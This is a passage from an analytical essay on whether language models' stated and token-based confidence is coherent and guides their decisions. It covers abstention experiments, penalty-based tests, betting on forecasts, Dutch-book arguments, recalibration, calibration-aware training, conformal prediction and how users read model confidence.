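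The researchers also estimate that 67% of steering's effect came from a shift of token probability from abstention to the answers, and 26% from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. But Gemma ran at a temperature of zero, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was the most probable option. A measure that includes the probability of abstaining will almost inevitably account for much of the effect.

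A cleaner test would derive the steering direction from Phase 1, before the model could abstain. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 comes closer because it derived the steering direction from stated confidence.

### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to rate silently, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right. The model was to give the answer if the rating was above a threshold $T$, and to output "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice if it was below. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

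A model that followed this rule exactly would switch from answering to abstaining as soon as the threshold passed its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a smoother curve, which one can write as

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - T_{50})/s}}, \qquad T_{50} = a + bC$$

Here $C$ is the token probability from Phase 1 in percent, $T_{50}$ is the threshold at which the model abstains half the time, and $s$ sets how gradual the switch to abstaining is. A model that followed the rule exactly would have $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $s$ close to zero. For GPT-4o, $a$ was −97.6, $b$ was 1.80 and $s$ was 31.

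The table applies the fitted curves to an answer with 80% confidence:

| Model | Threshold at which it abstains half the time | Abstention at a threshold of 0 | Abstention at a threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | 80 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 18% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 4% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76 | 13% | 65% |
| Qwen 80B | 67 | 9% | 75% |

All four models responded to both the threshold and their own confidence, and in GPT-4o the two had about equal effects. But none followed the rule closely. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o would abstain more than half the time when its confidence is below 54%, even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer.

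The comparison assumes that each model's silent confidence rating equals its token probability. But a model with a token probability of 80% might silently rate its answer at 50, and would then be right to abstain at a threshold of 60. Nobody can observe the silent rating, so some of the apparent failures to follow the threshold may come from using the wrong measure of confidence.

Gemma's results also depended on the prompt's wording, so it can follow a threshold but doesn't do so reliably. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80, and only about a third of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100. No answer can be more than 100% certain, so Gemma should have abstained every time with all 20, but with seven of them it abstained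 at most 80% of the time.

### Two partial readings of one state

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered in Phase 1. The probes explained up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability. Activations explained 27% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probability explained, and 45% of the variation in token probability beyond what stated confidence explained. Adding either measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. The researchers conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state.

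That is plausible, but some of the pattern was unavoidable because the model computes its token probabilities from those activations, and thousands of numbers usually hold more information than a single score.

The activations predicted later abstention better than the two measures combined. After controlling for both measures, the remaining signal still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even though abstaining wasn't an option when the researchers recorded the activations. However, the activations were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. The extra information may be a kind of confidence that neither measure captures, or something else that affects abstention, such as how familiar the options look. The researchers leave this open.

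### When wrong answers cost points

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval, which gives the model a scoring rule instead of a threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with confidence $c$ in its answer can expect to score

$$c \times 1 - (1 - c)\lambda = c(1 + \lambda) - \lambda$$

Answering is worthwhile only if this is at least zero, which means

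$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99.01% |

At the highest penalty, even a model that is 99% confident should abstain, though only just.

The researchers tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and the two smaller versions of GPT-5, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). The prompt gave the points but not the threshold, and asked for a "best answer" and a confidence in the same reply. Abstention rates stayed low and barely changed as the penalty rose to 100. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, made almost no difference.

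Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, but this doesn't settle whether it reflects an estimate of truth or a readiness to commit. The lack of change seems to fit an estimate of truth better, yet the models kept answering at every penalty, so there was no drop in commitment for their stated confidence to reflect.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if an outside program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. They divided the scores by $1 + \lambda$ to make them comparable across penalties. If a model answers everything, its normalised score, or utility, is its accuracy minus the required confidence. For example, a model with 30% accuracy and a penalty of 100 would score 0.30 − 0.99 = −0.69.

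The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

| Model | Utility of its own decisions | Utility with the rule imposed | Decisions that followed the rule | Average distance from the threshold when it broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | −0.610 | −0.033 | 12% | 20 points |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 19% | 46 points |
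| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 40% | 14 points |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | −0.790 | −0.369 | 49% | 5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | 62% | 31 points |

Almost all of DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's loss came from failing to act on its stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have lost heavily even if it had followed the rule every time, because its confidence averaged 85% on questions it mostly got wrong. Qwen3-Next-Think broke the rule about half the time, but usually by only a few points, such as a stated confidence of 95% when the penalty required 98%.

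Imposing the rule improved scores mainly by making the models abstain, and much less by picking out answers worth giving. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is higher than any of the ten models scored on these questions with the rule imposed. On the graduate-level science questions, the rule raised Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini to 0.007 at the same penalties, barely above the score for always abstaining.

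Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal confidence, and that its decisions may fit the internal value better. But answering nearly every question at a penalty of 100 would be justified only if that internal confidence were above 99% for nearly every answer. The models would then be consistent, but far more overconfident than their stated confidence implies.

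### Bets on future events

Pal and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three kinds of decision. In the betting experiment, the model had 100 dollars and saw a market price $q$ for an event, between 0 and 1. Someone who gives the event a probability $p$ should bet on it if $p$ is higher than $q$ and against it if $p$ is lower. To maximise average winnings, they should stake everything. If they instead care about proportional changes in their wealth (logarithmic utility), they should bet a share of it on the event equal to

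$$f = \frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

whenever $p$ is higher. For example, if the market price for heads on a fair coin is 0.25, the best stake is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or a third of the money.

The researchers began with this coin toss to check that the models understood the task. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all bet perfectly. Of the seven models, only the small Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

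The researchers then used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027. They asked each model for its own probability, then, in a separate prompt, showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time, which is worse than choosing sides at random. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been.

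The models may have revised their forecasts when they saw the market price, but giving the price some weight isn't enough to justify switching sides. Any weighted average of the forecast and the price stays on the same side of the price as the original forecast. For example, if a model's forecast is 60% and the price is 0.45, weighting them equally gives a new forecast of 52.5%, which still favours betting on the event.

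When the forecast was close to the price, random variation could change which side the model bet on. But the sides a model chose under the two kinds of utility were strongly correlated, at around 90%, so its bets were fairly stable. It seems more likely that the betting prompt consistently led to an estimate different from the earlier forecast. That prompt told the model to form an estimate before betting, but the researchers compared the bets only with the earlier forecasts. Comparing each bet with the estimate formed in the same reply would show whether the model had changed its belief or acted against it.

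### Searches and challenges

In the search experiment, Pal and colleagues asked 400 trivia questions and recorded the models' confidence in their answers. They then repeated the questions and offered a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", to be used only when the model was unsure.

In the challenge experiment, researchers told models that their first answer was wrong and recorded whether the models kept it. The questions covered code, general facts, graduate-level science and school maths.

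For each model, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model answered without searching, in one experiment, or kept its answer, in the other. Neither experiment assumed a correct confidence cut-off. A score of 1 means the rate always rises with confidence, and 0 means there is no overall trend. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a model that searched for 2% of its least certain answers and 1% of its most certain ones could still get a high score.

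In the search experiment, most scores were moderately positive, but they were close to zero for Mistral with stated confidence and for Llama with a token-based measure. Some models answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero.

In the challenge experiment, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, compared with 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores used a version of P(True). For the open models, the researchers also measured sampling agreement over 100 replies, and the choice of measure could reverse the result. On general facts, Llama looked very inconsistent with P(True), scoring −0.89, but fairly sensible with sampling agreement, scoring 0.64, even though its decisions to keep or change its answers were the same in both calculations.

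Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the experiments, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. The correlation with calibration varied widely, averaging about −0.09 for bets, 0.58 for searches and 0.31 for challenges. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to be near 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the data can't rule out a real link, but they are good reason not to use calibration as a substitute for testing behaviour.

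Simple changes to the prompt improved consistency in the challenge experiment. When Pal and colleagues asked the open models to add a percentage confidence to their answers, consistency with sampling agreement rose by 0.19 on average, but consistency with P(True) rose by only 0.01. Telling the models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others raised consistency with sampling agreement by 0.12 and with P(True) by only 0.06.

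The researchers consider two explanations for the gap between confidence and action. The measures may miss the confidence that guides behaviour, or models may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both are probably true to some extent.

### How the results can all hold

Kumaran and colleagues mainly asked whether a model abstains more often when it is less confident. Wang and colleagues set a harder test by asking whether a model abstains at the confidence levels where it should. GPT-4o passed only the easier test in Phase 4, where its confidence strongly affected its decisions but it often abstained when the rule required an answer.

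Differences between models may also matter, since none of the models that Wang and colleagues tested appeared in the four-phase study. But they can't explain everything, because the same model, GPT-4o, used its confidence to decide when to abstain and when to give in to a challenge, yet often bet against its own forecasts.

The tasks also require different calculations. An instruction to answer only above 90% confidence states the threshold directly. With a penalty of 10 points, the model has to work out that it needs to be 91% sure, and with a bet, it has to compare its forecast with a price. Difficulty with these calculations may explain small errors, but it doesn't explain ignoring a penalty of 100 points well. A model that is 76% sure doesn't need the exact threshold to see that it isn't worth risking 100 points to win one. Several of the models were also reasoning models, which should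 find this arithmetic easy.

Prompts also differ in how strongly they encourage abstention. In the four-phase study, abstaining was another numbered option. The Phase 2 prompt recommended it for safety, and the Phase 4 prompt described it as asking for expert help. RiskEval told the model to act as an expert test-taker and asked for its best answer. Gemma's response to the paraphrases shows that wording alone can make a model almost stop abstaining. Wording also mattered in Kumaran's later work, where GPT-4o's abstention rate halved when the prompt omitted the warning.

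Payoffs do sometimes affect whether models answer. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), an earlier study of multiple-choice questions found that frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, though they still didn't maximise their reward. Another study found that whether models answered depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. RiskEval gave no reward for abstaining, which may be one reason its penalties had so little effect.

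A model might also have usable confidence estimates but no general policy for acting on them. It may have learned to abstain when a prompt sounds cautious, but not to weigh its confidence against the stakes. This would explain why an outside program could make better use of DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's stated confidence than the model did.

Training results suggest that such a policy is hard to learn. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that reinforcement learning left models' decisions insensitive to a threshold in the prompt. In another study, a single model trained on many penalties responded to them only weakly. Models trained for one penalty each did much better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold applied from outside. So models can learn when to abstain at fixed stakes more easily than they can learn to adapt to new stakes.

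### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test which explanation is right by presenting the same decision to the same model in different ways. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that makes this easy. For a threshold $\tau$, a right answer earns $1 - \tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives a reward of 1 point and a penalty of 5.67, which is the same decision in RiskEval's format.

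The researchers would first record the model's confidence in each answer, then let it decide whether to submit that answer under several prompts. Each explanation predicts that a different change should help:

| Suspected obstacle | Change that should bring decisions closer to the rule |
|---|---|
| Turning a penalty into a threshold | Stating the required confidence next to the penalty |
| A prompt that favours answering | Keeping the penalty, but presenting abstention as a good response and no longer asking for a best answer |
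| No policy for using its own confidence | Showing the model its recorded confidence and the penalty, then asking only for the decision |

The last of these prompts must not mention the threshold. If the model then decides well, it can handle the penalty, and its difficulty is in using its own confidence to choose. The study of multiple-choice questions tried something similar. Its models chose better when the researchers posed the decision alone or divided the task into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value. But reasoning about expected value also handles the conversion from penalty to threshold, so dividing the task may have helped the models with that conversion, with using their confidence, or with both.

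The test also needs questions on which the model's confidence varies widely and separates right answers from wrong ones, with penalties that make some answers worth giving and others not. Otherwise, a model could do well by always abstaining, as on Humanity's Last Exam with high penalties, or by always answering, as on easy maths problems. Researchers should record several measures of confidence, so that a mismatch between the model's decisions and one measure doesn't automatically count as inconsistency.

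With an open model, researchers could also use steering to change the model's confidence signal by the same amount under a threshold prompt and a penalty prompt. If this changed how often the model abstained only under the threshold prompt, the model would have a signal that can guide its decisions, but the penalty prompt would not get the model to use it.

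## What incoherence would mean for decisions

Even if a model ignores its own confidence when it decides, a person or a program can still use the number it gives. The harm from a bad number depends on what is wrong with it. A user can measure overconfidence by checking the numbers against a record of right and wrong answers, and can then correct for it. Incoherence is a conflict between the model's answers to different questions, so a user who asks only one of those questions won't see it.

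### What each fault costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining to answer earns nothing, so that answering pays only above 90% confidence. A user who trusts a stated 95% expects to earn, per answer,

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 9 = +0.50$$

When GPT-4 Turbo gave its causal judgements a score of 95 or more, it was right 72% of the time. At that accuracy the result is

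$$0.72 \times 1 - 0.28 \times 9 = -1.80$$

Over 100 answers, the user expects to gain 50 points but loses 180. Reading a score of 95 as a 72% chance of being right prevents this loss, but the user then declines every answer, scores zero and gets no benefit from the model.

Whether a corrected score is worth more than that depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the penalty is only 3 points, answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above 75%. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time at scores of 95 or more and 60% of the time below that. Its high-scored answers would gain an average of 0.20 points each and the others would lose 0.60, so a user would benefit from accepting only the high-scored ones. GPT-4 Turbo was right 72% and 71% of the time in the same two groups, so neither group would be worth accepting.

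Incoherence can guarantee a loss. A system that assigns a probability of 0.80 to a claim and 0.45 to its denial will pay 80 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and 45 cents for one that returns a dollar if the claim is false. Whoever sells it both contracts collects $1.25 and pays out $1, so the system loses 25 cents whether or not the claim is true.

A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used such bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. De Finetti proved that some combination of bets is certain to make money against a finite set of forecasts if and only if no single probability function fits them all. Andrews and Sarkar base their test of language models on this theorem.

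The loss can happen even when no one is trying to exploit the system. Suppose a company lets a system approve spending on a delivery that may arrive late. One kind of preparation saves $100 if the delivery is late, and another saves $100 if it is on time. Asked about them in separate sessions, the system will approve up to $80 for the first and $45 for the second. Each approval looks reasonable on its own, but together they allow the company to spend $125 to save $100. The company loses money only if the system makes both decisions and the prices are close to its limits. If the system only ever decides whether to prepare for a late delivery, all that matters is how often deliveries to which it gives a 0.80 probability of being late do arrive late.

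Asking a model for betting odds directly is riskier than calculating them from its confidence. When Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4o for fair odds on its causal judgements, it offered even odds on 55% of its answers, and on 81% when they shortened the request. It kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. About two-thirds of its answers were correct. If the same was true of those with even odds, someone betting a dollar on each of them would have won about 33 cents per bet on average. Pawitan and Holmes suspect GPT-4o misunderstood the question, perhaps because they had asked for brief replies.

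Incoherence can also affect decisions that involve no bets. Suppose a company approves any plan with at least a 92% chance of success, and a system gives a plan a 95% chance but the plan's first step only 90%. The plan can't succeed unless the first step does, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. A manager who asks only about the plan will approve it, but one who asks only about the first step will reject the plan because its chance of success can't be higher than 90%. Whoever chooses the question therefore determines the decision, possibly without realising it.

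### When the numbers have to fit together

Long plans depend on coherence more than short ones. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan has about a 60% chance. A user can get that figure by multiplying only if the model's confidence in each step assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and if the product matches the confidence it would give for the whole plan.

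Questions that link several events seem to make models less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their fifteen models, about two stocks separately and then about both together. Adding the joint questions raised the profit a bettor could guarantee by about a quarter of a cent per dollar staked. Asking more questions could itself cause part of this rise, so they also compared sets of equal size, and the model's answers were still less coherent on the more tightly linked sets. The amounts are tiny for this model, but Andrews and Sarkar did not test the less coherent models on linked questions.

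Comparing options requires confidence that doesn't depend on how each option is described. A buyer choosing between suppliers rated 0.78 and 0.74 learns little from the difference if another description would move either number by 0.10. Adding information doesn't always make a model more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a news headline, or instructions for making the forecast, but more coherent when they added a summary of past returns.

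Confidence needs to stay coherent over time as a system takes in new information. Gemma 3 12B, for example, overreacts to opposing advice, which would lower a confidence of 90% to about 85% on average. A system that updated this way would buy a contract paying $1 if its answer is right for 90 cents, then be willing to sell it for an average of about 85 cents after consulting the adviser. By its own estimates, it should expect to lose money on these trades.

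Averaging the probabilities from several models is safe if each model is coherent, because an average of probability functions is itself a probability function. Otherwise the result can depend on which question each model was asked. Suppose one model gives a claim a probability of 0.80 and a second gives its denial 0.45. The second answer implies 0.55 for the claim, so the average is 0.675. But if the second model would have given the claim 0.70 when asked directly, the average would have been 0.75. With a threshold of 0.70, the decision would depend on whether the second model was asked about the claim or its denial.

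These problems don't arise when a user sorts one kind of case with one question and one threshold. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system that assesses whether lung nodules are malignant. The system asks a language model about every case in the same wording, then adjusts the model's stated confidence using cases with known results. A threshold chosen on those same cases determines which scans go to a specialist classifier instead. The raw confidence could be far too high, or could conflict with the model's answer to a related question, and the system could still work, because it uses the number only to rank and sort these cases.

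It may be better to have ordinary software apply the threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested models on emergency triage and found that capable models followed the probability thresholds in their instructions. But with reasoning switched off, the models mostly decided as if the threshold were low, even when the instructions raised it.

### What recalibration cannot repair

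ConfTriage adjusts its scores by Platt scaling, a standard method that converts a stated confidence $c$ to log odds and fits two constants to known outcomes. It can be written as

$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + B)}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the constants. If $A$ is positive, higher scores stay higher. The table uses $A = 0.4$ and $B = -0.2$, which turn a score of 0.95 into 0.73, close to GPT-4 Turbo's actual accuracy.

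| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Will the plan succeed? | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Will its first step succeed? | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Is claim X true? | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Is claim X true? (reworded) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Is claim Y true? | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Is claim Y false? | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The plan still gets a higher probability of success than its first step. Any curve that preserves order has this problem, since $g(0.95)$ must be greater than $g(0.90)$. Claim X still has two different confidences, although the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.17. A curve could close the gap only by being flat between 0.60 and 0.90, and then it would also erase real differences between claims with scores in that range.

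The curve brings the sum of claim Y's two numbers from 1.25 down to 1.02 only by luck. Another claim started out coherent, with 0.80 for true and 0.20 for false, and the same curve turns its numbers into 0.59 and 0.32, which add up to only 0.91. No single order-preserving curve can fix both claims. Both have 0.80 for true, so their denials would have to end up at the same value, but an order-preserving curve keeps claim Y's 0.45 above the other claim's 0.20.

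A user could fit a separate calibration curve for each wording or type of question. This would correct average differences, but it requires known outcomes for every wording, and individual claims could still conflict. Fixing the wording in advance, as ConfTriage does, avoids the problem as long as users don't need to ask anything else.

Recalibrating a model on a mixed set of cases can make its confidence less accurate in the hardest ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions where it had to choose a diagnosis, but its average confidence was typically only 75% to 85%. In one condition, where signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression competed, it was right in 4 of 9 trials with an average confidence of 73%. A single correction fitted to all the cases would probably raise the model's confidence,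 including in this condition, where it was wrong most often and already too confident. Nine trials are too few to show how large this problem is, but a good overall calibration figure would not reveal it.

### Rewarding honest confidence in training

Another approach is to train the model to give better numbers. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so they lose nothing by guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after reasoning and subtracted a penalty for the squared error of that confidence:

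$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, and it is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The reward for correctness is needed because, with the penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn a perfect score of 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70% would average −0.21. With the combined reward, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but the other answer averages 0.49.

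Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On similar questions, its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was about the same (62% versus 63%). On six other sets of questions, its calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. A user who relied on the model's stated confidence on those sets would still be off by about 21 percentage points on average.

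The training also made the model's confidences more coherent, although it wasn't designed to. On questions like those in its training, the model's confidences in rival answers added up to roughly 1. On unfamiliar questions they added up to more than 1, though the excess was smaller than after ordinary training. Confidences with this fault can still be useful for combining answers. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question and weighted each by its stated confidence, the result was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

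### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores to produce a set of answers that contains a right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of a single answer with a confidence. This guarantee holds even if the scores are bad.

To build the sets, an engineer first takes 99 questions with known answers and gives each right answer a score that is higher the worse it fits the model's output, such as the model's stated doubt about it. The engineer uses the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. This guarantee holds for any scores, including overconfident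 or incoherent ones, although poor scores make the sets larger.

The guarantee is an average over questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and their sets contain a right answer 97% of the time, the overall rate is 90% even if the sets for the hard questions do so only 62% of the time. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that averages can hide such differences between prompts. Without strong assumptions, an exact guarantee for every prompt would require sets too broad to be informative, according to *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), which instead guarantees the rate within groups chosen in advance. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared two methods on questions about inventions and landmarks. Both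 reached the target overall, but only the adaptive method came close to it in each category.

The new question must also be statistically similar to the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. *SConU* (2025) reports that practical question answering often violates this condition, and that coverage can fail even within a single subject.

Conformal sets don't combine well over several steps either. If the set at each of two steps contains the right answer 90% of the time, both do at least 80% of the time, because in the worst case the errors never coincide. For ten steps, the same reasoning guarantees nothing. Coherent confidences would do better, since they include how likely each step is given the ones before it.

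### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Recalibration, calibration training and conformal prediction all need known outcomes, which a forecast about 2028 doesn't have yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* whether coherence could serve as an early test of forecasting quality.

They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and turned them into related sets, such as an event and its opposite, or two events, both together and either one. Ten checks covered different rules of probability. To measure a violation, they imagined a market that opens at the model's probabilities and calculated how much a trader could be sure to earn by moving the prices. For a claim given probability $a$ and its denial given $b$, the profit is

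$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The measure is about 0.01 for 0.50 and 0.60, which is the limit they set for failing a check, and 0.075 for 0.80 and 0.45. The same excess over 1 gives a larger value near the ends of the scale. For example, 0.98 and 0.12 also add up to 1.10, but the measure is 0.045, more than four times the figure for 0.50 and 0.60.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the check on an event and its opposite for 58% of the market questions, and the paraphrase check for 56%. Newer models can be much more coherent, at least on the simple stock questions that Andrews and Sarkar used.

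More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between total inconsistency, measured by the trader's profit, and forecasting error was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. But errors on a general-knowledge exam correlated with forecasting error almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may reflect some models being more capable overall. The single check with the strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, compared the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The check on opposites was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

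Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve the forecasts of a small version of GPT-4o by having a program generate related questions and adjust the forecasts until they were consistent with one another. This made the forecasts follow the rule the program enforced more closely, but it did not reliably improve their consistency with other rules or their accuracy.

The trader's guaranteed profit is on the whole set of related questions, and a user may care about only one of them. For the claim at 0.80 and its denial at 0.45, the trader's best prices are 0.69 and 0.31. If the claim is true, moving to those prices improves the forecast for the denial but worsens the forecast for the claim. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning sign when no outcomes are available, but making a set of forecasts coherent doesn't replace knowledge.

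### What users make of a model's confidence

Most users judge an answer by its text and never see a token probability or a recalibrated score. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants saw the question and the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers measured by token probability or P(True).

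People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be part of the cause, since people tend to prefer longer explanations.

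The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", then kept only the ratings from cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People's ratings became better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have an alternative, and participants in this experiment could not consult another expert or wait.

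A model's stated confidence may say little about whether its answer is right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models answered 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. They consistently stated more than 80% confidence, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

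*Performance of the Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o on 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam. GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant, and four of the five answers with lower scores were wrong. But a hospital that had a nurse check only those five would miss 67 of the 71 errors, so a significance test can make a confidence score look more useful than it is.

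### Three ways to consult a model

Pawitan and Holmes describe three situations in which someone might ask a model to reconsider. They differ mainly in what the person already knows.

Someone who doesn't know the answer can ask the model to think again and trust the answer more if the model keeps it. How well this works depends on the model. On the formal fallacies, GPT-4 Turbo kept only 30 of its 250 answers after the simple prompt, but 28 of those (93%) were right, compared with 66% of all its first answers. On causal judgement, Mistral Large 2 kept 24 of its 187 answers, all of them right. GPT-4o kept most of its answers to the formal fallacies, but only 68% of those were right, little better than its 62% overall.

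At a penalty of 9 points, 93% accuracy would make GPT-4 Turbo's surviving answers just barely worth using. But only 30 answers survived, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. The filter also discards nearly nine answers in ten. A gentler prompt discards fewer, but surviving it is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

If a teacher who already knows the answers says "think again" only after mistakes, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the formal fallacies appears to rise from 66% to 99%. This is an example of the Clever Hans effect, because the improvement depends on the teacher knowing which answers are wrong. When the researchers challenged every answer, accuracy fell to 45%.

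Pawitan and Holmes also describe a worse version, in which a user with an opinion keeps prompting until the model agrees, then cites the model as an independent expert. The user may sincerely believe the model has confirmed the opinion.

They think the most productive arrangement is one where an expert doesn't know the answer but can recognise a good one. The model suggests answers, and the expert or a checking program judges them. Some systems for mathematical discovery work this way. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%. The model's confidence hardly matters, because a reliable judge rejects the failed attempts.

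Human experts do not always judge a machine's suggestions reliably. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the advice correct for the first ten images to build trust. When the advice was later wrong, the share of images that the least experienced radiologists assessed correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Even among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. The advice did not come from a language model or any other real AI system, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if experts defer to a language model even roughly this much, they will miss some of its errors, and a confidence score that flagged those errors would be valuable.

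### Does a useful instrument need to know how reliable it is?

A doctor can rely on a thermometer that has no sense of its own accuracy, because someone has tested it. One could say the same about language models. If a hospital has checked that answers with a confidence score of 95 on one kind of question are right 72% of the time, it can use the score without asking whether the model has a coherent sense of confidence. This seems right to me for the kind of sorting that ConfTriage does, which seems to raise no further philosophical questions.
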